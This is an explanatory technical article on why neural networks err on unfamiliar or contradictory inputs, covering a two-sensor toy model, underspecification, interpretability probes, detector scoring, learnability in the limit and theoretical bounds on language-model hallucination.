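# Finding what neural networks get wrong on unfamiliar or contradictory inputs

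## Unfamiliar inputs, contradictory inputs and what counts as an error

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its builders choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes until the program's outputs match the answers in a set of training examples. The builders then usually test the network on examples held back from the same collection. A high score shows that the network does well on inputs like the ones it learned from, but not how it behaves on other inputs. Systems in use often receive such inputs, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a robot is given an instruction that does not fit the scene in front of it.

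Several communities study the failures described below. Safety engineers build monitors that reject doubtful outputs while a system runs, machine-learning researchers write detectors for unfamiliar data, and interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a network to find out what rule it computes. Their vocabularies overlap but differ slightly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the gaps in current monitoring to this fragmentation, so this section first defines a few terms.

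### Training distribution, support and unfamiliar inputs

The *training distribution* is the process that produced the training data, including how often it produces each input. For a learner driver who practises at one junction on weekday mornings, it is the traffic and weather on those mornings: mostly cars, an occasional bus, and rain one day in four. The *support* is the set of inputs that the process can produce, however rarely. A fire engine crossing on red is in the support even if it comes only once a year, but a tram is not, because the town has no tracks.

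An *out-of-distribution input* is one that the process would produce rarely or never, so the fire engine and the tram both count. An *inconsistent input* is an out-of-distribution input whose signals are each familiar but never occurred together in training. Suppose the driver has seen green lights, but has seen police officers raise an arm only on mornings when the lights had failed. If an officer in the road then raises an arm while the light is green, the input is inconsistent.

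The research literature uses similar terms. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) distinguishes test inputs that training could also produce, though with different frequencies, from inputs outside the support of the training distribution. It calls the latter "out-of-combination" when each part lies in the range that training covered for that part but the combination is outside the support. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly describes an agent's situation as a list of elements. It requires every element with positive probability in testing to have had positive probability in training, though the combinations may differ. Many new combinations are harmless. A driver who has encountered buses and snow will probably manage a bus in the snow. The green light and the raised arm are harder because they call for different actions,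 which makes the input contradictory as well as new.

### An error needs a specification

These definitions don't define error. Calling an output wrong requires a *specification*, a statement of what the model should do on that input. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as a function Ω that returns the correct answer Ω(x) for every input x. A model f makes an error wherever f(x) differs from Ω(x). The correct answer is easy to specify for a clear photograph of a cat. It is harder to specify when they brighten a photograph of a dog until little of the dog remains, and they ask whether the correct label is still "dog". A contradictory input may have no specified answer because nobody thought about the case.

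For some contradictory inputs, people have already decided which signal to obey. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the instructions of an official directing traffic take precedence over lights, signs and road markings, and lights take precedence over priority signs. A driver at a green light must therefore stop if the official signals to. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) sets out a similar ranking for language models, with system messages first, then the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and text that a tool returns. If a developer has told the model to tutor mathematics without giving away answers, and a student asks for just the answer to a quadratic equation, the model should start on the factoring without giving the answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the written specification of intended behaviour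 in which the company keeps such rules.

In other systems, the right response is to raise a fault. A traffic-signal controller must never give two crossing streams the right of way. If a separate device at the junction detects an unsafe condition, it overrides the controller and sets all the signals flashing, according to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023). The Boeing 737 MAX originally lacked a comparable check, so wrong data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures how the aircraft meets the oncoming air, could activate software that pushed the nose down. The redesigned software compares two sensors to detect a failed one, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in text reproduced in a Senate Commerce Committee document. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* also lists a required cockpit alert for when the sensors disagree. The alert is useful even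 though two readings alone cannot reveal which sensor has failed.

A model may also abstain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the network's internal representation lacks the features its output normally relies on. Those features can be absent even when the camera image looks valid and the network makes a confident prediction.

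A network can abstain or raise a fault only if it has an output that means "something is wrong here". A classifier that can output only "open" or "shut" will give one of those two answers for any input.

### A model with two sensors

A very small model shows how such a classifier comes to prefer one signal. Suppose a valve is open (y = +1) or shut (y = −1), and two sensors report its state. In training, the sensors always agree. The first reads s1 = y, and the second, which uses a larger scale, reads s2 = 2y. The support therefore contains two inputs, (+1, +2) and (−1, −2). The model computes w1·s1 + w2·s2, and the sign of the result is the predicted label.

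On either training input, the output equals y·(w1 + 2·w2). The model fits perfectly whenever w1 + 2·w2 = 1, which is one equation in two unknowns, so infinitely many choices of weights fit perfectly.

Of the weights that fit perfectly, training finds (0.2, 0.4) when starting from (0, 0). The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The squared error here is (w1 + 2·w2 − 1)², since y² is always 1, and its gradient is 2·(w1 + 2·w2 − 1) times the vector (1, 2), so every step is a multiple of (1, 2). With a step size of 0.05, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2), then (0.15, 0.3), then (0.175, 0.35), halving the remaining distance each time. All points on this path have the form (c, 2c), and the only perfect fit of that form satisfies c + 4c = 1, which gives c = 0.2.

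These are also the smallest weights that fit, measured by w1² + w2², which is 0.2 for these weights, 0.25 for (0, 0.5) and 1 for (1, 0). The result holds for linear least-squares problems in general. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives it for gradient descent from zero. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) explains that it holds because the updates stay in the space that the training inputs span, and that space contains only one perfect fit.

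Now let the sensors disagree. On the input (+1, −2), sensor 1 indicates an open valve and sensor 2 a shut one. The output is 0.2·1 + 0.4·(−2) = −0.6, so the label is −1. The model has followed sensor 2, and the label carries no trace of the conflict. Other perfect fits behave differently:

| Weights (w1, w2) | Output on (+1, +2) | Output on (+1, −2) | Label on (+1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | +1, with sensor 1 |
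| (0.5, 0.25) | +1 | 0 | undecided |
| (0.2, 0.4) | +1 | −0.6 | −1, with sensor 2 |
| (0, 0.5) | +1 | −1 | −1, with sensor 2 |
| (−1, 1) | +1 | −3 | −1, with sensor 2 |

For any perfect fit, the output on (+1, −2) is 1 − 4·w2, which can be any number. On consistent readings every row gives the same answer, so no test on consistent data, however long, can distinguish the trained model from one that follows sensor 1. Training on more correct examples would not change the weights either, because the error on them is already zero.

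The output follows sensor 2 because of the units, not because sensor 2 is more reliable. If sensor 2 had read y/2 instead of 2y, the same procedure would have ended at (0.8, 0.4), and the output on the conflicting input (+1, −0.5) would have been +0.6, which has the same sign as sensor 1's reading. The preference also depends on the starting point. With the original units but a starting point of (0.8, −0.4), gradient descent arrives at (1, 0), which gives sensor 2 no weight. Deep networks have similar preferences, but they can't be derived in a short calculation.

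### Training data leave the choice open

Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how a practical training pipeline can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but can behave differently on data from elsewhere. Unseen combinations are a special case. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the solutions that fit the training data may include some that handle the parts of an input separately and some that do not, and that training loss alone cannot provably distinguish them.

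More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) treats the question formally. If every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, enough data will eventually reveal any difference between two candidate rules. If some inputs have no chance of appearing, this guarantee can fail, even when infinitely many different inputs can appear. In the valve example, a million different pairs of agreeing readings would still leave w1 and w2 undetermined.

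Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the standard example from image recognition. Birds mostly appear in photographs of nature and cars in photographs of cities, so a classifier can score well by recognising either the object or the background. To label a bird in a street correctly, it must use the object's shape. The photographs don't specify this requirement, so it has to come from knowledge about the task. They add that favouring colour or texture over shape could be sensible for traffic signs or medical images.

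Teney and colleagues expose this ambiguity by training several models on the same data and penalising any two whose outputs respond to the same changes in the input. In the valve example, the models (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) would avoid the penalty because each responds only to one sensor, and the two sensors are different. On a benchmark of questions about pictures, they obtained three models that gave the same answers on most training and validation data while relying on different parts of the image. To choose between such models, they still need outside information, such as test data of the new kind or an expert's judgement.

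### Looking inside: attribution, probes and interventions

When the test score cannot separate two rules, researchers use methods that examine how a model arrives at its output. An *attribution* divides the output among the parts of the input. For a linear model, the natural share of each sensor is its weight times its reading. On (+1, −2) the shares are +0.2 and −0.8. On the ordinary input (+1, +2) they are +0.2 and +0.8, so the heavy dependence on sensor 2 is visible before the sensors conflict. Larger networks have no such obvious division. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters.

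A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. In the valve model, we can treat the two products 0.2·s1 and 0.4·s2 as the activations. A probe could easily learn to read from them whether the sensors disagree, because the products then have opposite signs. But the model's label doesn't depend on this disagreement, since with readings of these sizes it always has the sign of sensor 2. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The readings used to train the probe matter too. On consistent readings, "the sign of sensor 1" and "the sign of sensor 2" are the same label, so a probe trained for either one on those readings alone is as ambiguous as the model.

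Unlike probing, a *sparse autoencoder* does not require researchers to name a property in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and researchers then inspect what each feature responds to. It can learn only from the variation in the activations it receives. On consistent readings the two products rise and fall together, so training does not push the autoencoder to represent the sensors separately. Barez and colleagues add that many of the features it extracts may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

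An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see whether the output depends on it. For the input (+1, +2), the output is 1. Reversing the sign of sensor 1 alone lowers the output to 0.6 and leaves the label unchanged, while reversing sensor 2 alone lowers it to −0.6 and flips the label. This shows that sensor 2 decides the label at these magnitudes, and the test requires no access to the weights.

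Vision researchers also test networks on contradictory pictures. In a 2019 experiment reviewed in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. Convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, more often named the texture's category, while people more often named the shape's. The 2026 paper cautions that such pictures show which cue dominates when the two disagree, but don't measure how much ordinary recognition depends on each. It adds that the network may still encode the shape internally when the texture decides the answer.

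*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) turns the idea into a protocol in which the texture of each training object matches the object's class with an adjustable probability p and otherwise comes from another class. The valve model corresponds to p = 1. The evaluation counts how often the classifier follows the object and how often it follows the texture when the two conflict. It also includes images with one cue suppressed, which help to distinguish a classifier that cannot recognise the object from one that can but follows the texture instead.

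### Scoring a detector

Many of these methods produce a warning score, a number that should be high on the inputs someone wants to catch. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well the score separates those inputs from the rest. It is the probability that a random input that should be caught scores higher than a random input that shouldn't, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

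For the valve, the score |2·s1 − s2| is 0 on both consistent readings and 4 on both contradictory ones, so its AUROC is 1. This score works because its designer knew how the sensors relate. A more common approach uses only the model's confidence and flags outputs close to zero. With the weights (0.2, 0.4), the output has size 1 on consistent readings and 0.6 on contradictory ones, and the AUROC is again 1. With (1, 0), the size is 1 in both cases and the AUROC drops to 0.5. With (−1, 1), the size is 1 on consistent readings and 3 on contradictory ones, so the detector ranks every contradictory reading as safer than every consistent one, and the AUROC is 0. All three models fit the training data perfectly, so the training data alone doesn't determine whether a confidence score will detect contradictory readings.

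An AUROC also leaves out a decision that any real monitor needs, namely how high the score must be before the alarm goes off.

### Unfamiliar input, wrong output, wrong rule

Whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the output is wrong and whether the model has learned a wrong rule are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The valve model shows that their answers can differ. Suppose the specification is "obey sensor 1" and the trained weights are still (0.2, 0.4). Every output on the training inputs is right, but the learned rule is wrong because its output on (+1, −2) has the opposite sign from sensor 1. The input (+3, +6) is outside the support, but the output, 3, still has the correct sign, as it would with any weights that fit the training data perfectly.

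If the specification changes to "obey sensor 2", the output of −0.6 on (+1, −2) becomes correct, although the input is just as unfamiliar. The model's rule is still wrong, because on (+5, −2) it outputs +0.2, which has the same sign as sensor 1's reading.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong outputs are related but separate problems. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treated them this way and tried the same simple score on both, the probability that a classifier gives to the class it rates most likely. Guérin and colleagues later simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, one that rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts every other. Across 27 test sets and two network designs, they measured the share of the classifier's errors that it caught. Where the unfamiliar images showed new classes of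 object, the median share was below 93 per cent, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. With images that were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had got right. The exact shares depend on the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images in each test, but even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs will miss the errors that a classifier makes on familiar ones.

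There is no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one illustration, brightening the images by a factor of two lowers a classifier's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 per cent. The classifier still gets most of the brightened images right, and whether they count as out-of-distribution is a matter of judgement.

We also cannot expect a classifier to recognise that an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by how far the activations they produced lay from those of the training classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The network had never needed the features that separate cats from dogs, because it only had to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. For the same reason, a classifier trained on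 cats and dogs may label an airplane as a cat or a dog with full confidence.

Dario and colleagues also consider what a system's designers intended. They distinguish the conditions under which the system should operate, the distribution its training data came from, and the inputs on which it is actually correct, which overlap only in part. They checked a public set of synthetic training images for runway detection against the intended range of landing approaches. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, about 64 per cent, fell inside that range. A model trained on the full set would have been familiar with thousands of views it was never meant to handle.

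The question about the rule is the hardest to answer from outputs. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can behave identically on every test while one relies on robust features and the other on a shortcut. The difference matters for errors only if some untested input makes their outputs differ, as (+1, −2) does for the valve. To find such an input for a large network, researchers can look for hints in its attributions and activations, then build a test input in which the suspected signals conflict. They still need the test because an internal explanation often captures one pathway behind a behaviour and misses others.

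## Why training on positive examples alone leaves errors uncorrected

The valve model learned only from readings in which both sensors were right, and many other networks also learn only from *positive examples*, which are training examples of correct, valid or normal behaviour. Their data contain no *negative examples*, which are labelled incorrect, invalid or abnormal. Archives of legal chess games and photographs of undamaged products contain only positive examples, and a language model is first trained to imitate every text in its collection. Such data don't label any output as a mistake. Training on them still makes many mistakes less likely, but only in contexts that the data contain.

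### What the training loss constrains

A language model is a *next-step predictor*. Given the text so far (the context), it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and these probabilities sum to one. (Real models use fragments of words, which makes no difference here.) Training lowers a *loss*, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole text x. Because p̂(x) is the product of the probabilities of the successive words, −log p̂(x) is a sum with one term per word, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word in its context.

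Suppose that in some context the words A and B are valid and each comes next half the time, while the word C is invalid and never comes next. A model that gives each word probability 1/3 has an average loss of log 3, about 1.10. The lowest possible loss is log 2, about 0.69, which requires giving A and B probability 1/2 each and C probability 0. A network computes these probabilities from one score per word. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the model's probability for that word minus the word's frequency in the data, which is −1/6 for A and B and +1/3 for C. Each step of gradient descent therefore raises the scores of A and B and lowers the score of C, even though C is never labelled invalid in the data.

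Training on positive examples alone works for a network that predicts words because the words' probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of one word lowers the total for the others. A network that judges single items "valid" or "invalid" has no such constraint between items. If all its training items are valid, it can reach zero loss by always answering "valid", so a detector trained only on normal items needs some other constraint.

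If a context never occurs in the training texts, the loss has no term for it, so the model could give C any probability there without changing the loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that a distribution over texts determines how a text continues for every beginning in its support. It sets no target for other beginnings. The network still produces an output for them, because it uses the same weights for every context and training on familiar contexts changes its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. The output is often right, but the loss doesn't measure whether it is. The valve model's answer to (+1, −2) arose in this way.

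A model can also create unfamiliar contexts for itself. In training it always continues text from the collection, but in use it also continues its own output. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) presents questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer first and then a false justification for it. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent, which suggests that many of the later errors came more from the first wrong answer than from missing knowledge. Agents that learn by imitation can compound their mistakes in a similar way.

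### Identifying a rule from valid examples

The argument so far concerns one training method. In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked whether any learner can work out a rule from valid examples alone. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes his model as a game. A *language* is the set of strings that count as valid. An adversary secretly picks a language K from a list that the learner knows, then presents the strings of K one at a time. It may choose any order and repeat strings, but every string in K must eventually appear. After each string, the learner guesses a language from the list and is not told whether the guess is right. The learner *identifies K in the limit* if all its guesses are correct from some step onwards.

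Suppose the list contains {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and also the set of all positive whole numbers. If a learner always guesses the set that ends at the largest number it has seen so far, it will be wrong forever when K is the set of all positive whole numbers. Always guessing the set of all positive whole numbers would fix that case, but the learner would then be wrong forever on every finite K.

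More elaborate strategies fail too, because the adversary can make any learner fail on some language in the list. The adversary repeats 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then repeats 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then moves to 3, and so on. If a stage never ends, K is the finite set of numbers presented so far, and the learner never identifies it. If every stage ends, the adversary has presented every whole number, so K is the infinite set, but the learner has guessed a finite set infinitely often.

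Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) restates it using a *tell-tale*, a finite set of strings from a language L such that no language on the list contains the tell-tale and is a proper subset of L. Identification is possible exactly when every language on the list has a tell-tale. In the example, {1, …, n} has the tell-tale {n}, because every language on the list that contains n also contains all the smaller numbers. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set with largest member m is contained in {1, …, m}, which is a proper subset of the whole numbers.

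Valid examples eventually expose a rule that is too strict, because it forbids some of them, but they cannot expose a rule that is too permissive, because it allows everything the true rule allows. For example, if a valve has two sensors that must agree, the rule "any pair of readings is acceptable" fits every consistent pair as well as the correct rule does. One contradictory pair labelled invalid would refute the permissive rule.

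Few interesting lists meet Angluin's condition. Identification in the limit is impossible even for the regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

### Generating valid strings is easier

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep the game but change the learner's task. Instead of naming K, the learner must output a string that belongs to K and that the adversary has not yet presented. It succeeds if all its outputs meet this requirement from some step onwards. They prove that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of infinite languages, which includes lists on which identification is impossible. (A finite language would eventually run out of new strings.)

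Their simplest example uses evenly spaced sequences of integers, some with a first member and others running without end in both directions. If the learner has seen 5 and 12, K must also contain 19, 26, 33 and so on, whatever its spacing and wherever it starts. The learner can therefore produce new members of K forever, but it cannot identify K, because an adversary can keep revealing smaller numbers, leaving the learner unsure whether K has a first member.

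In general the learner cannot find strings that are certain to be valid, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm relies on choosing narrow languages. Suppose the list begins with all positive whole numbers, then the numbers from 10 upwards, then those from 100 upwards, and the target language K is the second of these. A learner that keeps the first language until an example refutes it will keep it forever and may output 7, which is not in K. The algorithm calls a language *critical* if it contains every example so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. At step t it generates from the last critical language among the first t. Once the number 12 has appeared, the third language is ruled out and, among these three, the algorithm generates from the second.

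This works because the adversary must eventually present every string in K. Doing so eliminates each language before K on the list that doesn't contain all of K. Once those languages are gone, K is critical. Any critical language further down the list must then be a subset of K, so its strings are safe even if the method never settles on K itself.

The generator may lack *breadth*, producing only a narrow part of what is valid, because the languages it chooses may be ever thinner subsets of K. Karbasi and colleagues report that *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) found generation with breadth to be harder than plain generation, and in some cases as hard as identification. A useful language model needs breadth, since people ask it about almost everything. The theorem proves that such a cautious generator exists, but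 not that gradient descent finds one.

### Detecting errors is as hard as identifying the rule

A generator can stay valid by keeping to a safe part of K, but a detector has to judge whatever another system produces. In Karbasi and colleagues' version of the game, the adversary picks K and a set G, which represents everything a language model can output. The detector sees valid strings from K one at a time and may check whether any given string belongs to G or to any language on the list. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether G contains anything outside K.

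They prove that a detector exists for a list of languages if and only if the list is identifiable in the limit. One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. At step t, the detector takes the identifier's current guess and searches the first t strings of the domain for any that are in G but not in the guess. Once the guess is correct and t is large enough to reach any error in G, the detector's answer stays correct.

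The other half turns a detector into an identifier. At step t, the identifier considers the first t languages, keeps those that contain all the examples so far, and runs the detector on each as though that language were the model's output. It names the first one that passes. A language that is missing part of K drops out when one of the missing strings appears as an example. Valid examples can't rule out a language that contains all of K plus other strings, but the detector eventually rejects it because of those extra strings.

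Suppose K is either {1, …, n} for some n or the set of all whole numbers, and G is the set of all whole numbers. The adversary repeats 1 until the detector reports an error, which it must eventually do because K could be {1}. The adversary then does the same with 2, and so on. If every stage ends, K is the set of all whole numbers and G contains no errors, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

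Detection becomes possible for every countable list when negative examples are included, with the adversary required to present every string in the domain with a correct label. The method only has to check whether G contains any string labelled invalid. If G contains an error, its label will eventually appear, and if G has no errors, the detector never raises an alarm. The only negative examples that help this method are invalid strings the model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

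### From generating text to judging it

Gold's learner has to succeed on every language in a list. Kalai and colleagues instead study how often a language model trained on correct text produces plausible falsehoods. For example, in May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

Their argument is a reduction, a way of showing that one problem is at least as hard as another. The problem they compare with generation is to classify a string as valid or invalid. The test set for the classifier is half valid text from the training distribution and half errors picked uniformly at random from a set E of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we call a string valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If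 V is the set of valid strings, then

error rate of generation ≥ 2 × (error rate of classification) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability of the strings above the threshold under the model and under the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from both kinds of classifier mistake. An error that the classifier wrongly accepts has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test set, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that. Valid strings that the classifier wrongly rejects have half the weight in the test set that they have in the training distribution. The model must put about as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does, to within δ. Valid strings below the threshold can receive at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest falls on errors.

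The version with prompts has the same form, but the ratio is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. Suppose every prompt asks for somebody's birthday, and both the right date and "I don't know" count as valid. There are 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.0055. Suppose also that text from the training distribution always gives the right date, and that the model has memorised the dates for 80 per cent of the questions but has no information about the other 20 per cent.

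If the model guesses uniformly on the unknown birthdays, it gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier then rejects the right dates for those people, which make up 10 per cent of its test set. The table compares this model with one that abstains.

| Response to unknown birthdays | 2 × classification error | Ratio | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
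|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a date at random | 0.2 | 0.0055 | 0 | 0.1945 | 0.1995 |
| Answers "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0.0055 | 0.2 | below 0 | 0 |

The bound is close to the guesser's actual error rate but does not constrain the abstainer's, because the abstainer is miscalibrated. It answers "I don't know" to a fifth of the questions, a response that never appears in text from the training distribution. It would predict new text from that distribution very badly, since it gives no probability to dates that the text contains.

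Kalai and colleagues explain why ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss initially changes at a rate of magnitude δ, so a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by making this adjustment. They reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate, because a program that answers from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound constrains *base models*, which have learned only to predict text.

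### How many facts appear only once

In practice nobody knows what share of the questions lies beyond the model's knowledge. Kalai and colleagues estimate it from the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The estimate uses an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that if many items in a sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared yet.

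For large collections of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a rule of thumb that if 20 per cent of the facts appear only once in training, a base model will get at least 20 per cent of them wrong. The full theorem lowers this bound by subtracting three terms: the model's miscalibration δ, 2/364 for birthdays, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The resulting bound holds with probability at least 99 per cent. If δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate in the 20 per cent case is 18.0 per cent for a hundred million examples and 7.7 per cent for a million. For ten thousand examples, the term that depends on N is 0.90, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

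Negative examples would not help much with facts such as birthdays. A label that marks 3 July as wrong for one person rules out one date in 365 and gives no information about anyone else's birthday. In the reduction, the classifier fails on unknown birthdays because they follow no pattern, even though its training examples include labelled errors.

Other errors arise because the model is too simple to represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues consider a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Whether the sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it can't distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" is correct. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

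The birthdays also differ from the unfamiliar inputs defined earlier. The theorem assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so training could have included an unknown birthday but by chance did not. Kalai and colleagues treat prompts from outside that distribution as a further source of error. For example, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in the training data and may cause errors in some models.

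### Can enough good data make hallucination negligible?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used computability theory to argue more broadly that any language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues prove a version of this result but dispute its practical importance.

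The proof lists all computable models (h1, h2, h3, ...) and all inputs (s1, s2, s3, ...). It then defines the correct answer to input s_i as a string that none of the first i models outputs for it. Each model is therefore wrong on every input from its own place in the list onward. Model h5, for example, is wrong on s5, s6 and every later input. These "correct" answers are chosen only to make every model wrong, and they have no connection to facts that anyone might ask about.

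In reply, Suzuki and colleagues point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. If the number 1 comes up with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, then the infinitely many numbers above 20 have a combined probability of less than one in a million. They prove that, given enough examples, some training procedure can make the probability of hallucination as low as we like for any truth and any distribution of inputs, provided that every training answer is acceptable and the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

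The procedure in the proof memorises every training question with its answer, repeats the stored answer when the question returns, and otherwise outputs a blank. With enough data, nearly every question asked will already be stored. For an alphabet of 27 symbols, with 0.5 per cent of inputs longer than ten characters, about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ examples are enough, by the formula in the proof, to bring the error probability below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions about language, no cleverer procedure can avoid exponential growth in the number of examples needed in the worst case. Real language has regularities that a model can exploit, so the paper doesn't suggest that real models need this much data.

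Their reply succeeds against the computability argument and is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' bound. For a fixed distribution of questions, the singleton rate falls towards zero as the sample grows, and so does the error rate that the bound guarantees. But the theorem guarantees nothing about unfamiliar inputs. If 5 per cent of the questions in use are of a kind that training never produces, the memoriser outputs a blank for all of them, whether it has seen a million examples or 10¹⁹, even when its hallucination probability on the training distribution is almost zero.

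### What the limit results imply for finite training

Unlike Gold's game, real training ends. Real systems also limit input length, so there are finitely many possible inputs and finitely many sets of valid ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that every finite list of languages is identifiable, by Angluin's condition. Strictly speaking, Gold's impossibility result therefore does not apply to any system with a maximum input length.

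The remaining problem is that no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess. In the paper's example, the list has only two languages, all strings and the strings of even length. The learner can guess "even" until a string of odd length appears, then switch to "all," so it will eventually be right. But if K contains all strings, the adversary can present any number of even-length ones first, and the learner will guess wrong until an odd-length one appears.

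When examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary, a learner can also draw conclusions from what is missing. If odd strings are valid and make up one text in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand texts has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, but a sample of ten thousand has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance. A learner that has seen only even strings in ten thousand random texts can reasonably conclude that odd ones are invalid or very rare. A next-step predictor gets the same kind of evidence when a familiar context recurs many times and the word C never follows.

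The inference depends on an assumption about how often odd strings would appear if they were valid, and that assumption tends to fail for inconsistent inputs. Contradictory readings may be missing from the valve's data because they are forbidden, or because neither sensor happened to break during data collection.

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) prove a limit that applies to finite samples and does not require an endless game. Their learner must choose between two generators, one that outputs random numbers between 0 and 0.5 and one that outputs them between 0.5 and 1. In one world, the facts are every number in the lower half and a large but finite scatter of numbers from the upper half. In the other world, the halves swap roles. The training data are all true and are drawn equally from the complete half and the scatter. Because the scatter contains far more points than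 the sample, the data look the same in both worlds.

One generator is then always right and the other is wrong with probability 1, since a random number almost never lands on one of the finitely many scattered points. Whatever the learner's selection method and sample size, in some case it picks the wrong generator more than a third of the time. As with the valve's weights, the examples fit both choices.

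The construction is artificial, and it restricts the learner to two options. An unrestricted learner could repeat its training examples and never be wrong, but it would never produce anything new. Wu and colleagues show that it can do better if the set of facts is known in advance to belong to a sufficiently simple family. In their theorems, a simple family is one with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of items that the family can divide into facts and non-facts in every possible way. The harder question for any real network is whether its built-in preferences match the facts, and truthful training data alone cannot answer it.

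### Negative examples from feedback

Developers usually follow the first stage of training with *post-training*, in which people or automatic graders score a model's outputs and further training makes low-scoring outputs less likely. A low-scoring output is a negative example that the model itself produced, as Karbasi and colleagues' detection method requires. They regard their theorem as support for this kind of training. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

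Reinforcement learning can also change calibration. Plots that Kalai and colleagues reproduce from OpenAI show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards. Their lower bound on errors therefore need not hold for the finished model, which could in principle decline to answer whenever it doesn't know.

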